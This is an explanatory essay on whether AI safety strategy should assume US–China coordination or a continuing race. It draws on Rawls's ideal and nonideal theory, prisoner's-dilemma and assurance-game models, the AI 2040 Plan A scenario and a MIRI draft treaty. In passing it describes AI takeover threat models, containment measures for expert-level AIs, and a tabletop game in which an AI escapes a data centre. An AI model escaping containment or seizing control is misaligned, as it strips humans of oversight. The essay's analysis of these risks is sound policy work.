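# Should AI safety strategy assume ideal coordination or nonideal race conditions?

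## Ideal theory, nonideal theory and the AI race

AI safety strategy is the study of what governments, companies and researchers should do to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of it. Many disagreements in the field start from a choice like the one facing a researcher with a year to spend. She could work on a treaty that would hold the United States and China to a common limit on the most powerful systems, drafting the terms and working out how inspectors could detect violations. Or she could work on precautions, such as closer monitoring of models or tighter security around them, that one company could take by itself with competitors close behind and little time to spare. Suppose the treaty would do far more good if both governments signed it and kept to it, but most of her year would be wasted if either refused. The precautions would do less good,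 but they would require only one company's consent.

The treaty belongs to a cooperative plan, a safety plan that works only if the main rivals keep to shared limits. The precautions belong to a race plan, which is meant to work while the rivals go on competing. Forecasts about Washington and Beijing are relevant to the choice but do not settle it. What researchers prepare can change what governments are able to agree to, and it is far from obvious how much a plan should adjust to the misconduct its author expects from others. Political philosophers have debated how much to adjust for half a century, in work on ideal and nonideal theory.

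### What an ideal is for

The American philosopher John Rawls introduced the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, ideal theory is the study of which principles would govern a perfectly just society. He made two main assumptions. The first was full compliance, meaning that nearly everyone accepts the principles and acts on them. The second was favourable conditions, meaning that economic, technological or cultural hardship is not severe enough to put the principles out of reach. Nonideal theory deals with cases where an assumption fails. Under partial compliance, for instance, some people follow the rules and others do not, and citizens have to decide what they may do about an unjust law.

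Rawls's ideal theory held fixed some general facts of human life, among them that material incentives motivate people, and rejected principles that real people could not keep up over time. He agreed that injustice was the more urgent problem, but argued that ideal theory had to come first because it supplied "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of injustice. The equivalent claim about AI would be that nobody can plan sensibly for a race before settling what well-coordinated development would look like. Critics have disputed Rawls's ordering ever since, most influentially Charles Mills and Amartya Sen in the mid-2000s. Mills thought that ideal theory worked as an ideology that drew attention away from actual oppression. Sen thought it was irrelevant because we can compare two options without knowing the ideal one, just as a climber can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing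 anything about the highest one in the world.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three uses of an ideal, which the philosopher Jacob Barrett, himself a critic of ideal theory, distinguishes. First, an ideal can be a benchmark for judging how far a situation falls short. An analyst might imagine a world in which every leading developer opens its systems to outside inspectors, and mark actual developers down for each departure from it. Second, an ideal can be a target, a long-term goal that guides present steps, even if that sometimes means giving up a quicker gain elsewhere. The US-China deal that the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040* would be a target for a government that funded verification research today because the deal will need it. Third, an ideal can be a gauge of which responses to other people's failures are permissible. On a view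 that goes back to Rawls, only nonviolent disobedience is permissible in a nearly just society, while more may be permissible under grave injustice. A state would use an ideal as a gauge if it asked whether it may sabotage a rival's data centre after the rival has broken a limit that fair terms would have put on both.

An ideal can work well for one of these uses and fail for another. It can serve as a benchmark even if it is unattainable. A target has to be reachable, and it has to include institutions as well as principles, since people who share every principle still disagree about which institutions would realise them. If it were proven that China would never sign a treaty, the treaty would therefore fail as a target but could still serve as a benchmark. Benchmarks can also mislead, because the arrangement that most resembles the ideal is not always the next best one. This is known as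 the problem of second best.

The vocabulary of ideal theory reached AI early. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the new field into three clusters and named the last "AI ideal governance". Its question was "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?" He had two reasons for asking. First, people who have worked out what they want are better placed to steer towards it, which uses the ideal as a target. Second, he hoped that an attractive picture of a shared future would persuade rivals to cooperate in the first place. This second use does not fit neatly under benchmark, target or gauge, because the ideal itself changes how many people comply. Dafoe wanted the picture to be politically stable and to give powerful parties a reason to accept it, so he was closer to Rawls's realism than to utopian writing.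 He put the study of races, and of ways to end them, in a separate cluster on politics, and described ideal governance as the least developed part of the agenda.

Philosophers in this debate argue about justice, whereas AI strategists mostly argue about how to avoid catastrophe, so some of the philosophical arguments do not apply to AI strategy. A strategist who can estimate takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems seize control from humans, can rank a policy with a 5 per cent risk above one with a 10 per cent risk without describing a perfect world. The estimates are hard to make, but describing a perfect world would not make them easier. Critics of ideal theory often recommend trying out reforms, learning from the mistakes and correcting them. That advice also suits AI strategy poorly, at least where the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

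Other parts of the debate apply to AI almost unchanged. AI strategists also have to decide whether to give up a likely gain now for a better but doubtful arrangement later, and what those who would have complied may do when others do not. Justice also remains a concern. Dafoe's list of catastrophes includes robust totalitarianism as well as misaligned systems, so a plan that prevented extinction by giving one government permanent power over everyone else would fail by his standards.

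### What a plan assumes, and about whom

Authors of "ideal" plans make assumptions for different reasons, which the label doesn't specify. A perfection assumption describes the best world. An author might assume that every signatory keeps a treaty simply because the best world would have no cheating, not as a prediction. A scope assumption defines where the plan applies. For example, treaties between governments presuppose that governments can still direct the companies on their soil. A reader who doubts this has reason to think that the plan may not apply, not that it is wrong. A feasibility assumption accounts for human limits from the start, for example by assuming that states follow their own interests.

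Simplifications are different again, since they serve only to make a problem manageable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that two identical countries have the same information and that exactly one of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a system that can stand in for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. They present these assumptions as limitations of the model rather than as a description of the world.

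Whether "unrealistic" is a strong objection to an assumption depends on why the assumption was made. It is a serious objection to a feasibility assumption. It doesn't count against a perfection assumption unless the author has begun, without saying so, to treat the ideal as a target. If the assumption is a simplification, the critic has to check whether the conclusion still holds without it.

Pessimistic assumptions need scrutiny too, because assuming non-compliance as a precaution can make it more likely. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, treat AI companies as if they were driven only by profit. They did not find this plausible but wanted to study a kind of worst case, and they warned that people who treat companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise the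 same worry about states in *Against racing to AGI*. A country that races because it is sure its rival will race may give the rival its reason for racing.

Authors can also idealise one actor while being realistic about another, for example by expecting nothing of Beijing but a great deal of a company's board in San Francisco. Someone who proposes a treaty with intrusive inspections assumes that the parties are dishonest and that the inspectors are close to ideal. The precautions in the opening example take the rivals as they are, but they depend on a rather idealised company whose managers keep paying for safety after a competitor has pulled ahead.

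Assuming full compliance idealises the parties' knowledge and competence as well as their willingness. Askell and colleagues observe that a company may defect unintentionally because it does not foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. Where an agreement's terms are vague, each side may also be unable to tell whether the other has kept them. A government could sign a limit in good faith and still break it because its officials do not know what a data centre is running or because its regulator is not competent to stop it. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to AGI first. Keeping that promise takes willingness, knowledge of how close the other project is, and sound judgement about whether it is safety-conscious and shares OpenAI's values. More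 goodwill would not supply the knowledge or the judgement, so a plan that treats all three simply as "cooperation" will tend to prescribe the wrong remedy.

### Two kinds of race

How much the assumption of compliance matters depends on what a rival gains by not complying. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If one or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by *c*, which represents shared dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war between great powers.

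As an illustration, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter. If both countries stay at the baseline, each can expect 6 (half of 10 plus half of 2). A country that accelerates alone can expect three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 2, which is 8, minus the cost *c*. The table gives each country's expected payoff for a low and a higher value of *c*, with country 1 first in each pair.

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 3 |
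|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the cost is 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if the rival is careful, and 5 rather than 3 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful, getting 6 rather than 5, but it still does better to accelerate if its rival does, getting 3 rather than 1. Each would be careful if it were sure the other would be. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries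 are careful and get 6, and one in which both accelerate and get 3. The first game becomes the second when *c* rises above (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating alone before the cost, which is 2 here.

The two games call for different plans. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back gains by exploiting that restraint. A cooperative plan then has to change the payoffs, for example through penalties for cheating or a guaranteed share of the benefits for whoever comes second. In an assurance game, the payoffs already favour mutual restraint, and the parties lack only confidence in each other. Under Askell and colleagues' rule, a party has enough confidence when holding back has the higher expected payoff, given the probability *p* that the other side cooperates. With a cost of 3, this requires 6*p* + 1(1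 − *p*) to be greater than 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two thirds. With a cost of 1, holding back is not the better choice at any value of *p*. Inspections and other forms of verification raise *p*, so they can rescue an agreement in an assurance game, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma they help only if countries caught cheating are penalised.

Suppose the researcher with a year to spend develops technical precautions that work so well, and spread so widely, that they reduce the shared harm from racing from 3 to 1. If both countries were going to race anyway, each is better off, with a payoff of 5 instead of 3. But the precautions have also turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement that would have held without enforcement now needs it. Whether anything like this would happen between real governments depends on quantities that nobody has measured, but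 the example shows that work on a race plan can alter the prospects of a cooperative one.

People disagree about which game the United States and China are in, and the answer depends on how much danger each perceives. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ties the answer to the probability that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it. If victory is worth *W* and doom is a loss of size *D*, the race becomes an assurance game once that probability exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 per cent for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad.

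Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a weaker result by revising a standard prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Since mutual restraint is also worth 3, racing is now only as good as restraint against a restrained rival, but it is still better against a racing one. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what.

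A symmetrical table also leaves out one country's lead and the danger that a racing country can add. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include both in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Besides the two games above, they find a situation in which both sides pause out of self-interest, and another in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. In that last case, partial compliance is the stable outcome. More trust would not persuade the laggard to pause, because it already expects the leader to pause and races for that reason.

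Real negotiators would probably face a mixture of these obstacles. In 2018 Dafoe judged AI less suited to international agreement than other fields because compliance is hard to verify and the temptation to defect is strong, though he thought technical research might ease the first problem. Some strategists prefer a plan that does not depend on which game the great powers are playing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prioritise measures that avert strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, including a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They advise against trying either to win the race or to slow it.

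## The case for designing safety plans around cooperation

Advocates of cooperation argue that safety planning should aim partly to change the game the great powers are playing. They object that a plan built to work in any game, though appealing, takes the game as given. Their case rests on the general argument that reformers who always take the best available next step can end up with no good steps left.

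The philosopher A. John Simmons made this argument in 2010, in reply to Sen's remark about comparing mountains. He imagines a mountain range in which height stands for justice. A climber who hopes to reach the highest peak one day can't choose between two nearby peaks by height alone, because the taller one may not lead to the highest. The taller one is the obvious choice only if both lie on equally good routes to the summit. Simmons therefore thinks that reformers should ask whether a policy makes the ideal easier to reach in the long run, and not only how much injustice it removes now. Following Rawls, he adds that the policy must be politically possible and morally permissible.

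The argument applies only if some short-term improvements make the best outcome harder to reach. Otherwise, policymakers could reach it by making one improvement after another. Some AI policies do seem to involve this tradeoff. For example, a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival might merge its AI companies into one secret national project. This would improve security and stop the companies from racing one another, but the rival would have no way to check what the project was doing, and so would have little reason to accept a shared limit later.

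Data centre construction is a more ordinary example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, discussed it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026. If the United States and China agreed on limits tomorrow, inspectors could confirm that each side had switched its chips off, but getting monitored data centres running would take perhaps six to eighteen months, even with a crash programme. If governments had required monitoring equipment in new data centres from the start, it would have added roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each. A government aiming for a deal has a reason to pay that, but one that looks only for the next improvement has little, because equipment that lets a rival look inside is mostly useful once there is a deal.

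Supporters of an AI deal can also rely on a weaker premise than Simmons's. They only need to identify a future that is much safer than the one the race leads to and that still lets people choose what comes next, even if they don't know which future is best.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

The most detailed description of such a destination is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by six authors led by Thomas Larsen, published in July 2026. It follows their recommended plan, Plan A, from 2027 to 2040. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in every field, arrives at the end of that period. In the same imagined world without the deal, it arrives in 2030, after an intelligence explosion in which AI systems do the AI research and progress becomes too fast for humans to supervise.

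The turning point comes in 2029, when an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing, explains China's motives in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Chinese leaders share American fears about social disruption and loss of control. They are also behind, so a tie that both sides enforce would suit them better than a race they expect to lose.

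Neither government trusts the other, so the deal begins with computer chips, which inspectors can count. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips by telling manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers and sending auditors to the factories.

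They also have to find the chips that already exist. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a close commentary on the scenario and its supplements, the first declarations come from companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Within a year the declarations extend to every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. Investigators compare sales records, satellite images and inspection results. Alexander estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the scenario itself, each side becomes confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. Either way, the authors expect some cheating to succeed.

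During that first year all new training stops. People can keep using existing models, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that the centres are only running those models. Research restarts in 2030, in data centres that both sides audit. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train the models, but they have to publish nearly everything about how they do it, while customers' conversations stay private. The two countries limit how capable the models may be. They raise the limit together, at the same rate, as they gain confidence that the next level is safe.

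In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable. The pause is set at this level in the belief that humans could still contain such systems even if some were misaligned. The data centres' connections to the outside world would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search people for storage devices as they left, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. These defences would not contain a superintelligence, but behind them an enormous workforce of expert-level AIs would spend several years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what their developers intend. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, humans start to hand control to AIs that they have good reason to trust, and development towards superintelligence resumes.

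Alexander argues that two countries that had managed all this would still have reason not to go more slowly, because delay has dangers too. Arms control agreements can break down over time. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project with hidden chips amounting to 1.5 per cent of the world's supply might also achieve its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a computer of the size a university might own can train a dangerous system, inspectors could not find every such computer. The plan's timetable therefore depends largely on how people are expected to break the rules.

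### Which actors the plan idealises

Although ambitious, *AI 2040* is not ideal theory in Rawls's sense. According to Alexander, America is wise in it "by narrative fiat", but its rivals have to behave believably and will undermine the United States whenever that serves their interests. *AI 2040* presents the plan's adoption as a recommendation and its effects as predictions.

There is a good reason to treat the two countries differently, which is that the advice is meant for Washington. It can reasonably assume that Washington will follow it, but not that the other country will cooperate. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics assumes that the patient will take them, because advice that already allowed for refusal would be useless to a willing patient, but she doesn't assume that the bacteria will cooperate.

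The authors don't completely idealise Americans, either. In the scenario, AI makes the United States so rich that by 2032 every adult citizen receives a dividend of $45,000 a year, while people abroad average $1,200. Hamamoto notes that the authors call this gap "a concession to political reality". Kokotajlo would prefer equal shares in the long run, and he admits in 80,000 Hours that the scenario could have distinguished its recommendations from its predictions more clearly.

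A larger difficulty is that the plan runs for eleven years, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and each new administration has to keep choosing restraint while the companies it regulates grow richer. The AI Futures Project has seen restraint break down in its tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of its hundred or so games began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average than the rest. But in one of them the players limited computing power without making research transparent, alignment research made little progress for several years, and a new American administration then removed the limits and lost control of the AIs. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice. The organisers supplied the initial agreement, so the games are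 weak evidence that a deal would work, though they are better evidence about what could go wrong after one.

The plan also relies heavily on regulators. Kokotajlo thinks that, once in force, it is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system they sincerely believe is safe, most probably in the early years, when they have little experience. This could happen even if no party cheats. He thinks the second most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because tensions grow too high or a war over Taiwan ends the inspections.

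### What the odds imply

The authors think the plan will probably not happen. Eli Lifland, one of the six, compared it with its main alternatives in a supplement. The table gives his median estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors put on each plan happening, as Hamamoto reports them.

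| Plan in *AI 2040* | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies to gain time | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
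| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview gives odds of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or "something like it", and this looser description should get higher odds than Plan A alone. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan since it was published, according to the introduction to his interview with Lawfare, a law and security publication.

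The strongest quantitative argument for cooperative plans doesn't require a deal to be likely. Lifland's median estimates put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D. If they are right, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points, while shifting it from Plan D to Plan C raises that chance by only 0.15. A researcher who cares only about takeover should therefore work on the deal if her year would raise the probability of Plan A at least a third as much as it would raise that of Plan C.

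How much the deal helps depends on how bad the race is, and the authors disagree widely about that. They put the chance of avoiding takeover at 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A. For Plan D, their estimates range from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research). The deal therefore improves the odds by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's view, but by at most 26 on Greenblatt's, in which case a modest race plan that is easier to bring about starts to look competitive. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

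Plan A would be dangerous even if it succeeded. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe under the plan, and the supplement's range implies a 19 to 30 per cent chance of takeover. He compares the plan to Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Other forecasts in the scenario matter less to the argument. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that any realistic future includes the 50 per cent economic growth that the scenario forecasts for 2032. If he is right, there would be less money to win voters and smaller countries over to the deal, but the dangers that motivate it would remain.

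### A stricter agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a different agreement in November 2025. They drafted it as a treaty, article by article, with a commentary that traces its provisions to existing agreements. *AI 2040* lets capabilities rise under a ceiling, while the MIRI agreement holds them roughly where they are. Work towards superintelligence would resume only when someone could do it safely, with no date set in advance.

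The treaty's main limit would be a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform, and on further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers could do runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times the cap. To enforce the limit, governments would move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities where inspectors could check how it was used.

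A cap on computing power would not stay effective on its own, because better algorithms can produce a more dangerous system with the same number of operations. The MIRI researchers would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is the sharpest difference between their plan and *AI 2040*, which proposes that companies publish their methods.

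Participants in a LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about the two approaches. One commenter wanted penalties for sharing advances in machine learning, arguing that openness has driven most technological progress and would drive progress in machine learning too. Another asked how a deal could survive if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. Kokotajlo conceded that restrictions might have benefits but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

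The treaty relies on the United States and China to lead a coalition, but not on either of them to be honest. It does assume that both will accept major sacrifices. The proposal acknowledges that the treaty would give up the benefits of more advanced AI, end the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. It also acknowledges that inspections could leak secrets and that the treaty would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though fewer in its view than the present course. According to the proposal, the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time, but progress in AI could weaken it, and the political will for it did not exist.

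The two camps differ mainly over how long a deal would last. The MIRI agreement resembles Plan S in *AI 2040*, an indefinite halt, which Kokotajlo says might be better than Plan A. He and his co-authors still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to break down. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the arms race would then resume, possibly in worse circumstances. Researchers would also have learned less about alignment because they would have had no stronger systems to study. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would move towards favouring a halt if he saw evidence that deals could hold for decades. People who think alignment would take humanity many decades worry instead that the expert-level AIs of the 2030s would not solve it in time.

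If Plan A breaks down, the world would by then have far more chips with which to race. Plan A proposes to address this by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres. A halt would keep the number of chips smaller, but governments would gain less from their restraint.

The mountain image is less helpful here, because people who agree on cooperation still disagree about its end goal. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, adds that the scenario seems to deliberately avoid calling the final handover to AIs wise. Fortunately, the early steps are largely the same. Both plans need governments to know where the chips are and be able to check how they are being used, so a researcher can work on verification without first choosing between the plans.

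### Whether the terms amount to a deal

In the title of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the pseudonymous critic 1a3orn questions whether the plan is a deal at all. 1a3orn treats the scenario as a proposal about what people ought to do and distinguishes two kinds of objection to it. Internal objections are that an attempt at the plan would fail by its authors' own standards. The others are that the attempt would destroy things 1a3orn values, as 1a3orn expects it to. Whether the plan is a deal is a fair question to ask of any cooperative plan, because an agreement normally specifies what each party owes and what counts as a breach. *AI 2040* describes in detail how the two countries would watch each other, but is much less detailed about what each may do.

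Cooperative plans face a real bargaining problem. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists questions that cannot be settled by inspections, such as who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability ceilings and who may enter sites with links to the military. He thinks the AI 2040 plan avoids them by offering China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

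Kokotajlo accepts that much of the deal is unsettled and thinks this is realistic. He told 80,000 Hours that the countries would agree on transparency, and then each would regulate its own companies. If one saw something alarming in the other's data centres, it would complain, bargain or threaten until they settled the matter. Hundreds of people on each side would be in constant contact, and the rules would become more formal over time. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials coordinated continuously against a common enemy despite deep distrust of one another.

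This answers part of the worry. Nobody in 2029 could specify the right safety test for a system that engineers will design in 2034, so any workable agreement has to leave the test open. Some terms are also more definite than Friedman's questions suggest. Hamamoto finds that the scenario gives 35 per cent of computing power and robots to the United States, 20 per cent to China and 45 per cent to everyone else, and Kokotajlo stresses that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. That is a compromise between the two deals Friedman thinks impossible, although neither government has shown that it would accept this split.

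Leaving the rules open, however, is a problem for a plan whose appeal is that nobody has to trust anybody. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, which lets each country take its time without fearing that the other is cutting corners. In an assurance game, inspections should make each side more confident that the other is holding back. But an inspector can report only what a rival is training, and if the parties have never agreed whether that kind of training is allowed, the report will start a dispute. The MIRI treaty's numerical caps give inspectors something definite to check, though fixed numbers become outdated as algorithms improve.

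### Reasons to publish before anyone has agreed

Kokotajlo and his colleagues filled in so much detail without waiting for political interest, partly to set a minimum standard. Alexander remembers Kokotajlo calling the plan a floor, meaning that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres, or weaker safety rules in order to beat China, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. Voters can make that comparison only if the rival proposals are equally concrete. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through the other well-known proposals in comparable depth. He invites their supporters to try, because writing out a plausible story in which a policy succeeds tends to expose its hidden drawbacks.

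The other reason is that political possibilities can change faster than anyone can draft a treaty. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in crises, when whoever has a plausible plan ready can shape what follows. Kokotajlo thinks that people in Washington know what is feasible now but are poor judges of what will be feasible after a few more years of AI progress. In many of his group's games, the players acting as leaders let the race continue until some incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then abruptly agreed to shut everything down, usually too late. Real leaders may act differently from players in a game, but if they behaved at all similarly, they wouldn't have months to work out how to count chips.

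Karl Popper argued in 1945 that utopian blueprints tempt rulers to sacrifice living people to a distant goal. A deal that lets governments decide which AI research may proceed could also be dangerous, because an aspiring dictator could use it. Luisa Rodriguez raised this worry when she interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, and he replied that dictatorship is more likely when one group gets far ahead in secret. Plan A forbids intelligence explosions, exposes the values that developers put into their models, lets companies in many countries catch up, and creates no global regulator. His answer is a persuasive reason to prefer the plan to a race, but it doesn't rule out dictatorship. In one of the group's games, researchers solved alignment, but an American president made himself dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

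A distant ideal may also be demotivating, since readers could reasonably give up on a plan that has perhaps a one-in-ten chance. Alexander reports the opposite effect on himself, after a year or two of near despair, but he helped to write the scenario. A better answer is that aiming for cooperation can lead to work that one country can do alone. Kokotajlo wants the American government to track chips, hire AI experts, protect whistleblowers and limit how much computing power companies spend on automating their own research. He now wishes that the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before it approached China, because Beijing would take a proposal more seriously from a government that had already made real sacrifices. In August 2026 his group published tentative options for such rules, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable American models. China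 would gain some ground in the meantime, but Kokotajlo thinks this is acceptable, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that slowing the leader slows them too.

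## The case for designing safety plans around the race

A researcher can accept every estimate in *AI 2040* and still think her year is better spent preparing for a race. *AI 2040* itself estimates that there will probably be no deal. Raising the chance of a deal may do about three times as much good as raising the chance that the leading company is careful by the same amount. But a researcher who knows the managers of one company may well have more than three times as much influence on them as on two governments.

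Preparing for a race also takes time, and people may neglect it while they hope for something better. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and that they should prepare for a world without one. After ChatGPT alerted the public, a pause looked more attainable and effort moved towards it. He thinks this shift was right at first but has now gone too far. He says newer members of the field often don't know that anyone took preparing for a world without a pause seriously, and that some people would give up the chance to handle a race competently to make a pause infinitesimally more likely.

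### Starting from the failure

Philosophers including Sen, Elizabeth Anderson, David Wiens and David Schmidtz defend what Barrett calls the problem-solving approach, in which reformers identify an injustice, work out what causes it and look for a remedy. As Sen points out, people didn't need a picture of a perfectly just world to see that abolishing slavery would make the world more just.

Anderson, who writes about racial segregation in the United States, adds that an ideal can lead us to misdiagnose a problem. Someone who pictures an ideal society in which race makes no difference to how people are treated may conclude that any policy that takes account of race is unjust, even one meant to undo segregation. Wiens recommends what he calls institutional failure analysis, which means studying the process that produces a bad outcome before designing an institution to prevent it. Schmidtz objects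 to theories that assume everyone complies with the rules of justice. We need those rules largely because we can't count on one another to behave well, so such theories leave out much of the problem.

Schmidtz's objection applies strongly to AI. Rivals race partly because they don't trust one another, so a plan that assumes mutual restraint skips the hardest part of the problem. A planner who followed Wiens would start with what is going wrong now. If spies could copy a company's best model within weeks, she would work on the company's security. If managers kept releasing systems before their safety staff had finished testing them, she would try to find out why the managers were hurrying.

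### Why distant targets are hard to use

Simmons's climber can plan a route because he knows where the summit is. Critics who raise the epistemic objection to long-range targets doubt that reformers know anything comparable. A reformer would have to know which institutions would be best, which of them she could bring about, and which present steps lead towards them. If three followers of Rawls favoured free markets, a welfare state and socialism respectively, they couldn't agree on whether nationalising health care was a step forward.

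Social change is also hard to predict because opponents respond to each reform, and because it depends on technology, which is hard to predict too. Philip Tetlock's research suggests that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on social and political questions more than five to ten years ahead. The deal in *AI 2040* lasts eleven years, during which AI transforms the economy.

The objection applies even when officials have some idea of what would help. Suppose a government can take a precaution that is certain to cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points, or spend the same effort on a step towards a treaty, and the treaty would cut the risk by 40 points. If the step is sure to make the treaty 10 points more likely, it cuts the risk by 4 points on average, and the government should choose it over the precaution. But suppose officials are only 60 per cent confident that the step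 helps, and think that otherwise it makes the treaty 10 points less likely, perhaps by alarming the other side. The step then makes the treaty only 2 points more likely on average, which cuts the risk by 0.8 points. The government should take the precaution, even though its officials think the step would probably help.

Popper also objects that reformers' ideas about the best arrangement change as they learn, and that the best arrangement itself changes with conditions. Steps they have already taken may then lead away from the new aim, and this can happen again each time the aim changes. For example, a government might spend years training inspectors to find large clusters of chips, only for developers to learn how to train dangerous systems on many small computers in different places.

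Defenders of ideal theory usually reply that reformers can set a target using their current best guess and revise it as they learn. The AI 2040 team says much the same about its own plan in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (July 2026), quoting Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. The Normandy invasion quickly diverged from its plans, as the planners knew it would, but it would have been hopeless without them.

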